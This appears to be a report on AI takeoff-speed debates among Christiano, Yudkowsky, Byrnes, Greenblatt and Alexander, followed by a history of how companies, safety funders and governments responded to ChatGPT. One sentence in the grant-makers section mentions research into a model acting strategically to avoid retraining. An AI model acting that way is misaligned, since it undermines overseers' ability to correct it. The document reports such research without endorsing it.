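Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make tools, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these tasks could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, unlike evolution, are trying to produce useful intelligence, so Christiano expects them to find easy improvements as soon as they become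 available.

He holds this view with some doubt. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in September 2021. He agreed that one can always find a precursor to an invention, but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew only slightly slower than it did.

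He argues that a slightly worse AI may exist but not be exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. If boards respond only to striking results, investment will arrive in a burst after the breakthrough rather than growing with each small advance.

Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic growth. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval and deployment cause most of the delay, and self-driving cars need permission to use the roads. A dangerous AI would act without permission, so the economy could look normal until shortly before a disaster.

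On evolution, he accepted that progress should look somewhat different when designers are aiming for general ability. But he argued that a small genetic change had turned an animal evolved to do what chimpanzees do into one that could build nuclear plants, so such changes must be possible. He saw no reason why developers should find a weaker, highly profitable technology several years before they came across such a change.

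The two also disagreed about AI that improves itself. Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, another will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. A chain reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one neutron in the next generation on average, and shrinks if it produces fewer. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold, while one with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to about a 22,000th of its original level. Since nearly identical systems can behave so differently, the mediocre AI might precede the great one by only a month or an hour.

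Alexander was not persuaded by this comparison. He argued that any AI that can keep improving itself will eventually make significant progress, because self-improvement has no equivalent of the neutrons that escape from a reactor. He thought programming assistants such as OpenAI's Codex were probably already speeding up AI research slightly, but that this did not mean superintelligence was days away.

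### MuZero and EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up a new result that he thought might refute Christiano outright. The two discussed it for much of that day and the next, and several other researchers joined in (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021).

The result concerned MuZero, a program DeepMind introduced in late 2019 that learns to predict how a game will unfold and uses its predictions to plan. EfficientZero, which appeared about two years later, adapted MuZero to learn from far less experience. It learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Its mean and median scores relative to human players were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best.

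Yudkowsky thought the ratio of scores was meaningless and asked how many more frames the older method would need to catch up. Gwern guessed that the most data-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many.

One of the changes was simple. MuZero's model of the game learned from a few numbers at each step, such as the reward. EfficientZero also compared the next state it had predicted with a description of the frame that actually followed, which gave it at least a few hundred numbers to learn from. Beth Barnes, one of the participants, called this "a super obvious thing to do" and remembered people talking about it around 2018. She didn't see why DeepMind hadn't tried it. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, speculated that it might have made the program worse at board games.

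Yudkowsky thought civilisation normally neglects good leads in this way. If two years could pass before anyone made a large and fairly obvious improvement to one of the most advanced AI systems of the time, he would not be surprised if the work that finally led to general AI had also been neglected.

Christiano disputed both the size of the jump and its relevance. MuZero had not held the record on this task even when it first appeared. SPR, the best method in late 2020, came from a small academic group and had better predictions but no planning. EfficientZero combined SPR's kind of prediction with MuZero's kind of planning, which an academic would probably have expected to work. Christiano guessed the experience needed had fallen by factors of about four, two and four in three successive years, so another fourfold gain fitted the pattern. He suspected the true gain was more than fourfold,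 which would make it somewhat surprising.

More importantly, few people had been trying. Learning Atari games in two hours had almost no commercial value, and he saw no sign that DeepMind had worked hard on it. If DeepMind had put in as much effort as EfficientZero's developers and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress.

Richard Ngo, another participant, objected that DeepMind believed learning from little experience was important for general AI and used games to measure progress. He argued that if smooth progress depends on people working directly towards general AI, DeepMind's failure to work on this problem should count against Christiano's view. Christiano answered that there was about a 50 per cent chance DeepMind had found this particular test uninteresting. Ngo pointed out that the company had put considerable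 effort into other Atari projects.

Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research, rather than from an obscure area whose methods had been less profitable than others until a few months earlier. Christiano agreed that it depended on something like that. He expected such research to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and he thought EfficientZero was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He thought many people would already be excited about a method that came within a factor of four of the best on useful tasks, even if it was not the best at any of them.

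EfficientZero therefore shows that a leading laboratory can overlook a good idea for two years, but it shows this only for an area where success was worth little. Christiano said he would be more troubled by a major application that came from clever insights in an uncrowded field. For example, he would have been really surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be crucial for robotics.

When he and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly surpassed earlier Go programs, Christiano again argued that too few people had been interested in AI to fill in the intermediate steps. He expected far fewer sudden jumps once investors were putting trillions of dollars into AI. The two eventually bet on when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Yudkowsky was only slightly more confident than Christiano of an early win, so the outcome could provide only weak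 evidence about takeoff.

The debate moved some readers towards Yudkowsky. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first fell by about 4 per cent, to 69 per cent. In an informal survey using a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median rose from 5 to 7.

### Byrnes's ignored approach

Christiano assumed that investors would notice a promising alternative while it was still weak. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives a reason they might not. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning able to work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's. The essay offers little defence of his claim about language models, although most of its conclusions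 depend on it.

His evidence for the alternative is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, without further changes to it. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and nobody knows how it works. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover.

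He expects work on this core to look unimportant until very late, because a new approach will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do things that language models can't, and language models can already do a lot. He compares such work to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has enthusiasts and a few niche uses but that most of the field ignores.

Byrnes thinks that once the new approach does something impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and 0 to 2 calendar years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. At the low end of Byrnes's estimates, a single training run would take the system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, perhaps within a week.

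Byrnes expects a short interval because he thinks the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models gain abilities quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks this becomes much less effective near the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching human level would take most of the work, and going further would mainly take more training. He also guesses that such a system could train on a single consumer graphics card, using a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022, so tens of thousands of groups could build one.

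Byrnes differs from Yudkowsky in not needing AI to improve itself. He explains this with a formula from Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect language models to take off quickly usually assume that recalcitrance will rise but optimisation power will rise faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone finds the right approach, so progress would be fast even if optimisation power stayed the same.

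Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when someone could have invented them many years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. But that problem is difficult rather than neglected, and Byrnes says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. He attributes the long wait for a breakthrough largely to difficulty, and argues that people neglect the partial progress just before the breakthrough because it looks worse than a language model.

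### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that weaker versions of the new approach would come first. Developers could combine them with language models, so that progress partly merged with existing trends. They could also use huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient algorithms. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also argued that a simple core does not guarantee quick development, because modern language models took many years to build even though he thinks a 30-page guide could explain their core.

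Another commenter argued that evolution works through small changes that are each useful on their own, so the brain might combine something like 20 innovations. If so, researchers could find a few of them, build a partly capable AI, and still need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes answered that an AI with only some of the essential parts could do nothing that language models can't, so his count of 0 to 30 person-years would not yet have started.

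This answer makes his estimate harder to test, since any slow progress can count as happening before the starting point. It also returns the dispute to the question of what investors would fund. A system with half of the brain's tricks might be only slightly worse than a language model at some useful tasks, and Christiano had argued that this would be enough to attract a lot of money. Byrnes's argument requires nearly everyone to ignore such a system.

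Greenblatt also suggested giving a brain-like system far more human writing to imitate than any person could read, so that it became useful sooner and at a lower level of ability. Byrnes thinks this would hinder the system, because a person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat the phrase in similar situations would not help her learn. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from imitation and that developers need only find some way to benefit from the data, even if the brain's algorithm can't use it directly.

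They also drew different lessons from Go. Byrnes had said that AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to become far better. Greenblatt pointed out that Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimated that ten times more compute improved AlphaZero by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the human scale. At that rate, going from skilled (2 standard deviations above the median player) to strongly superhuman (7.5 above) would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI systems that are matching top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take tens of thousands of times more compute.

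Some of the Go evidence favours Byrnes. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the related program AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt warned that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. A larger version of the program seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels.

Byrnes suggested comparing language models to the older Go programs, which were already fairly good, and his new approach to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt took this as support for his own view. If the comparison holds, language models will automate a substantial share of human work before the new approach arrives, and that approach will then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best humans. The change would be fast, but it wouldn't come from a small group with a few chips.

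Their remaining disagreement is about what would slow the final stage. Byrnes says that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name a bottleneck that would let a system become impressive but keep it short of superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one, and says researchers who got stuck could draw on some 100,000 papers about the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang". Greenblatt says the bottleneck is efficiency: he expects early versions to need about a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers to take a while to close that gap. In a July 2026 addition to his essay, Byrnes replied that the many small efficiency gains in language models came from their dependence on data and computing, which a brain-like system would not share.

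### Alexander on the next paradigm

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) addresses people who think that general AI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, one version of the rule gives the chance of waiting more than another *t* years as

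*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine more years and a 25 per cent chance of one within three. Deep learning was 16 years old by his dating, which gives a 25 per cent chance of a comparable advance within about five years. Alexander gives the same figures. They rest on very few breakthroughs, and choosing different ones would give different waits.

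Alexander agrees with Byrnes that alternatives to language models are neglected. He thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing them while language models keep improving with scale. But he thinks the companies already have proposals for new paradigms "lying around". If language models stopped improving, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while the companies tried these proposals, and then progress would continue from where it had stopped.

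He also describes a computing overhang. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computers, so a new method could reach full scale much sooner. This is in tension with his expectation that progress will resume at its old rate. If the new method were much more efficient and could use all the existing data centres at once, progress might well be faster. Alexander bases the old rate on what happened after earlier paradigm changes, when the field had much less unused computing power.

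### Does slowing down build an overhang?

The premises about accumulation and rapid gains also support an argument against deliberately slowing AI development. If labs stop large training runs while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever resumes first can make a bigger leap than was possible before the pause. On this view, steady progress would be safer because developers would use each improvement as it arrived.

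One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave figures that suggest how large the effect might be. A training run of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 in five years. A developer who paused for those five years could then buy nearly seven times as much computing with the same budget. The jump would be larger if developers saved money during the pause or if researchers kept finding better algorithms in small experiments.

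The overhang argument fails if the slowdown also holds back whatever would otherwise accumulate. Chip makers invest less when they expect fewer sales, and investors have less reason to set money aside for AI when it earns less. Some improvements also need large experiments. For example, a strict limit on computing could have delayed DeepMind's correction of the scaling laws, which took hundreds of training runs. A cap on the biggest training runs is much more likely to build an overhang if it leaves chip production and research alone than if it slows them too.

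The argument also holds only if nearly all developers slow down. If only the leading developer does, its rivals keep using each improvement, and the leader loses its advantage without a large overhang of unused gains building up. Even a large overhang causes a jump only if developers can use it all at once. A rule that let training runs grow in steps after a pause would spread the gains out.

Even if an overhang builds up, a pause doesn't by itself make powerful AI arrive sooner. Without the pause, the same chips and ideas would have been available by the same date, and developers would have had more practice with them. Progress would be faster after the pause because developers would be catching up to where they would otherwise have been. A given capability would arrive later, but people would have less time to adjust to it step by step.

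A slowdown that pushes researchers into more dangerous work could be an exception. Byrnes worries that campaigns against language models help researchers trying to replace those models, since they can present their work as the safer alternative. In his scenario, limits on giant data centres would help only slightly, because the dangerous approach would need so few chips. The computing overhang for that approach exists whether or not anyone slows language model development.

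He is also pessimistic about slowing down once the new approach works. Slowing down would require one group to have a large lead and excellent secrecy, and to give up that lead to test its system carefully. He thinks this could slow takeoff by months at best. He also thinks banning secret AI development would make things worse, because takeoff would be even faster if others learned how the method worked.

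### What response speed can show about takeoff

Measured response times help test the premise that the field neglects good ideas. They show that well-funded laboratories have overlooked such ideas for a year or two, as with EfficientZero and, by Gwern's account, the scaling of language models. If Christiano is right, these cases should become rarer as more money enters the field, a prediction people can check. But response times start from a result that others could have noticed, so they can't show how long it will take to discover something nobody has found, or how many people would ignore a breakthrough that has no impressive results yet. Greenblatt estimates that takeoff will last roughly six months to a few years, which overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 2 years, although the two disagree about almost everything that happens beforehand.

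Response times also don't determine how large a jump would be. That depends on how much ability a given amount of work or computing produces, which Greenblatt and Byrnes debated using their Go figures. Jumps could also occur without any neglect. After the 2021 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. Gwern repeated his point that such a trend doesn't show which abilities will appear, since a model with an error of 0.8 bits per character could be useful when one at 0.9 was largely useless. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in other measures, such as jobs or revenue, if his critics said which ones they cared about.

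A fast response by competitors can also make progress smoother without giving everyone else enough time to react. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, researchers publish a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Christiano hopes the strange effects of earlier systems will alarm people into acting before then. Yudkowsky doubts this because Covid spread in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the vaccines they needed.

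## After ChatGPT: how fast investors, grant-makers and governments moved

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot based on a successor to GPT-3, on 30 November 2022. Little of its technology was new, but anyone with a web browser could now use it, so people who had never read a machine-learning paper could see what language models did. The release therefore gives a common starting date for comparing how fast investors, grant-makers and governments responded.

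Companies responded within weeks. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research took about two years to start expanding its technical grants in earnest, and later judged this too slow. Governments issued statements and set up new bodies within a year, but the European Union could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026.

| Who | Response | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
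|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Press reports describe a "code red" at Google | by 22 December 2022 | under 1 |
| Companies | Microsoft and OpenAI announce a multibillion-dollar investment | 23 January 2023 | 2 |
| Governments | UK promises £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models | 24 April 2023 | 5 |
| Governments | China's interim rules on generative AI take effect | 15 August 2023 | 8 |
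| Governments | US president signs an executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 11 |
| Governments | UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | 11 |
| Governments | EU AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| Governments | New US president revokes the executive order | 20 January 2025 | 26 |
| Funders | Open Philanthropy reports a larger technical safety programme | 6 March 2025 | 27 |
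| Governments | EU duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Governments | California's law on frontier developers takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 37 |
| Funders | UK Alignment Project awards its first grants | 20 February 2026 | 39 |
| Governments | EU gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 44 |

### Companies and investors

Public knowledge of Google's first reaction comes from New York Times reporting, which other outlets relayed. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) appeared 22 days after ChatGPT's release. Google feared that people would ask a chatbot instead of using its search engine. According to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reassigned teams to build AI products before a conference expected in May. Business Insider's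 *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reports that he also turned to the company's founders, who had stepped back in 2019.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT. It could do this because it already had large language models and had mainly lacked the will to release them. Google took much longer to become a serious threat to OpenAI. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI's chief executive declared a code red over Google's Gemini models in December 2025, three years after Google declared one.

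The two-month gap between ChatGPT's release and Microsoft's January 2023 investment is also misleading, because ChatGPT was probably not what persuaded Microsoft. Its executives had seen GPT-4 in August 2022, five months before the deal. OpenAI (2023) described the deal as a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" that followed earlier ones in 2019 and 2021. Microsoft did not disclose the amount (DW, *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI*, 2023).

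Capital spending (capex), the money companies put into buildings, chips and other equipment, responded much more slowly. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a review by the investor Charles Fitzgerald, tracks the four biggest spenders. Microsoft raised its capex by 45 per cent in 2023. In the same year Meta cut its total, and Amazon cut spending on its cloud business. Google's capex had been flat or falling for a few years and rose sharply only in 2024, by 63 per cent. Fitzgerald takes this as a reminder that even companies with data centres worldwide need more than a year to respond to an alarm with new construction.

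Once spending accelerated, it kept growing at a steady rate. Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle grew by 72 per cent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 66 to 78. It used regulatory filings because the companies define capital expenditure differently when they talk to investors. The filings do not show how much the companies spent on AI, but the companies attribute most of the growth to it.

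Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* calculated that the same trend would bring the five companies' spending to $770 billion in 2026, which now looks about right. As of October, the four largest planned to spend $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Oracle spent about $35 billion in 2025, according to Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*. If Oracle spends only that much again in 2026, the total would be $755–775 billion. The Oracle figure comes from an investing platform's tally, which is a weaker source than the filings.

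The companies are now running out of their own cash to spend. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that cash from operations was growing by about 23 per cent a year and cash capex by about 70 per cent, and projected that capex would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. It expected Alphabet to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both reached it sooner. Of the big four, only Microsoft took in more cash than it spent in the third quarter of 2026, though Alphabet's figure also included a fine and a large bill for stock.

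Investors reacted quickly to those results. On 30 October the hundred companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Plans for capital spending, which depends on orders placed long in advance, barely changed. Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late, Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount, and the companies expected to spend considerably more in 2027.

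### Grant-makers

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away money mainly for Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It already thought AI might be dangerous before ChatGPT, and had started funding AI safety seven years earlier. In 2016 it saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years, according to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

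It was nevertheless slow to spend more on technical research. The organisation committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), wrote that "in retrospect" this rate was "too slow", that it should have expanded such grants earlier, and that "we're now playing catchup".

Berger gives two main reasons. The organisation struggled to hire senior people who could judge this kind of research, and a search for an outside expert failed. It was also disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants, and he thinks it was too slow to revise that opinion as AI improved. Better models let researchers look for behaviour that people had previously only predicted, such as a model acting strategically to avoid retraining, and test remedies.

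The delay therefore came after Open Philanthropy had noticed the danger and believed in it. The organisation had outdated views about whether money would help, and too few people to spend it. Berger reports a similar problem with information security, which includes protecting a model's parameters from theft. Open Philanthropy had recognised early that this was important, but in recent years nobody on its staff had clearly been responsible for it.

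Giving then rose very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 across technical safety, security and training people for the field. This category is wider than the one covered by Berger's $50 million figure. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

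The organisation also shortened its procedures. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Staff time is still the main limit on how much the grant-making organisation can give.

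Other donors are increasing their giving too. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main private funders with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. Its entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The list counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, and many entries are guesses. For example, it puts Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025, about $50 million above that organisation's own figure. About $250 million of the 2026 total would come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to the field in 2025.

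Much of the private money for safety research depends on the success of AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the couple's stake at about $500 million and says they moved it into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of donations at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock-market listings. If AI shares collapse, funding for safety research could shrink while existing models remain in use.

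Public research funders started early but on a small scale. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in grants for safe AI in October 2023, under a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced its Alignment Project in summer 2025 with £15 million. By the first awards in February 2026, the fund had grown to over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that. The average project gets about £450,000, and the fund is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

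### Comparing the two kinds of money

Safety funding is tiny next to capex, but since 2024 it has grown faster.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Growth, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $251 billion | $416 billion | $720–740 billion | about 2.9 times |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety, security and fieldbuilding commitments | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion | about 6 times |
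| Capex per dollar of those commitments | $1,490 | $1,190 | $730 | about halved |

These growth rates make the safety funders look faster than they were. They start from 2024, when the largest funder thinks it spent too little, so part of the increase makes up for earlier delay. Coefficient Giving also counts commitments that cover several years, while the four companies' capex totals cover a single year. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, the source of the capex trends above. The gap in dollars is also growing, because between 2024 and 2026 annual capex will have risen by about $480 billion and these safety commitments by less than $1 billion.

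However, the ratio compares different kinds of spending. Most capex pays for data centres that serve customers, and safety research doesn't need infrastructure on that scale. The figures also leave out what AI companies spend on safety themselves. A better test is whether more money would still pay for useful work, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, the staff shortage that held up its grants in 2024 now affects the whole field, and more money will take some time to fix it.

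### Four kinds of government response

Governments can react to a technology with a statement, a new institution, a binding duty or the enforcement of that duty. Each takes longer than the one before unless the government already has some of the necessary laws or institutions. The next table shows how many months after ChatGPT's release each first appeared in five jurisdictions.

| | Statement | Institution | Binding duty | Penalties |
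|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 (draft rules) | already had one | 8 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 11 (summit declaration) | 5 | none | none |
| United States, federal | 8 (company pledges) | 11 | 14, ended at 26 | none in the order |
| European Union | 11 (summit declaration) | 15 | 26 (banned uses), 32 (general-purpose models) | 32 (banned uses), 44 (general-purpose models) |
| California | – | – | 37 | 37 |

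China was the first country to put binding rules on generative AI into effect after ChatGPT's release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, and the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August. Providers of services that could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. On 31 August, Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public with regulators' approval.

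The regulator could work this quickly because the measures drew on existing data and cybersecurity laws, and the algorithm registry was already running. Separate rules on synthetic images, audio and text took effect on 10 January 2023, 41 days after ChatGPT's release, but they were not a response to it, because officials had completed them five days before the release.

The measures also had a narrower aim than later laws in Europe and California. They dealt mostly with chatbots' output to the public, including political content. The April draft would have required training data and output to be accurate. Under the final version, providers had to take effective steps to improve accuracy. It also exempted organisations that did not offer their systems to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a very capable model for its own use without following these rules.

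Britain was the quickest to build a new institution. In April 2023 it promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. But the declaration was not legally binding, and developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily.

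In the United States, seven AI companies made voluntary safety pledges at the White House in July 2023. President Biden's executive order of 30 October used a law on defence production to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 took, and to share the results of their safety tests. Officials had 90 days to put this requirement in place. An executive order does not need a vote in Congress, which made this speed possible but also meant that the next president could cancel the order alone. Donald Trump did so on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it.

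Congress passed nothing comparable. Senate leaders held forums on AI in 2023, but Berger says these did not lead to meaningful legislation in 2024. He saw less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and an organised lobby against regulation. The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, held in France in early 2025, dropped "safety" from its name and included little on the subject. Berger finds some of this easy to explain, since more money was at stake and AI had caused no large public harm, but he had not expected so much opposition.

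Governments were also interested in more than safety. Berger and Oehlsen observe that since ChatGPT, governments, especially those of the United States and China, have prioritized competing in AI and securing chips. The same event can lead one department to write rules and another to speed up development.

States passed the first American laws aimed at frontier developers. California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024 that would have made developers assess the risks of large models before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a lighter bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect three months later. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns and sets penalties of up to $1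 million per violation. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, 49 months after ChatGPT's release.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on a list of high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Most other systems had few duties or none.

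This scheme did not properly cover models that could do many different things. A language model has no single intended use, so its developer would have had almost no duties under the draft beyond making sure people knew they were talking to a machine. GPT-3 had been public for almost 11 months by then, but few people in Brussels or in most AI laboratories seem to have concluded from it that general-purpose models would soon matter most.

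National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between member states, proposed text that mainly exempted general-purpose systems. In 2022 France proposed putting duties on them. The member states adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left the details of those duties for later. The European Parliament added a detailed set in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for the underlying models, but negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December.

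Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

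Negotiators reached agreement 12 months after ChatGPT's release, so disagreement accounts for only about a quarter of the time before enforcement. Another 20 months passed before the duties applied, while the institutions formally adopted the text and companies prepared. Fines began a year after that. Lawmakers planned most of this 32-month delay to give companies time to adapt and the Commission time to hire staff.

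The duties for high-risk AI, the centre of the original draft, will apply later still. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

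The bans on certain uses have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late, also apply now, but the high-risk duties they started with do not. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of companies and authorities involved. A few dozen companies at most develop large general-purpose models, and one office in Brussels supervises them. The high-risk duties affect far more companies, across the economy, and authorities in 27 countries must enforce them. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

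### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. In a 2011 book on the subject, the American law professor Gary Marchant gave two causes. Statutes describe the technology of their day and stay the same while it changes, and legislatures and agencies have become slower to update the law.

The 2021 draft of the AI Act assumed that a system has one intended use, which stopped being true of the most important systems while lawmakers were still discussing the draft. Enforcement against general-purpose models became possible 63 months after the proposal. At a doubling time of seven months, METR's time horizon would grow roughly 500-fold in that period.

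Slow procedure explains only part of the delay. The US executive order and China's interim measures show that a government can impose duties within about a year when it already has the powers to do so. Postponing the Act's high-risk duties took eight months from proposal to law, compared with 39 for the Act itself, so a legislature can move fast when the change is small and a deadline is close. Loosening a rule is probably also easier than imposing one, because the companies affected will not fight it.

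### Collingridge's dilemma

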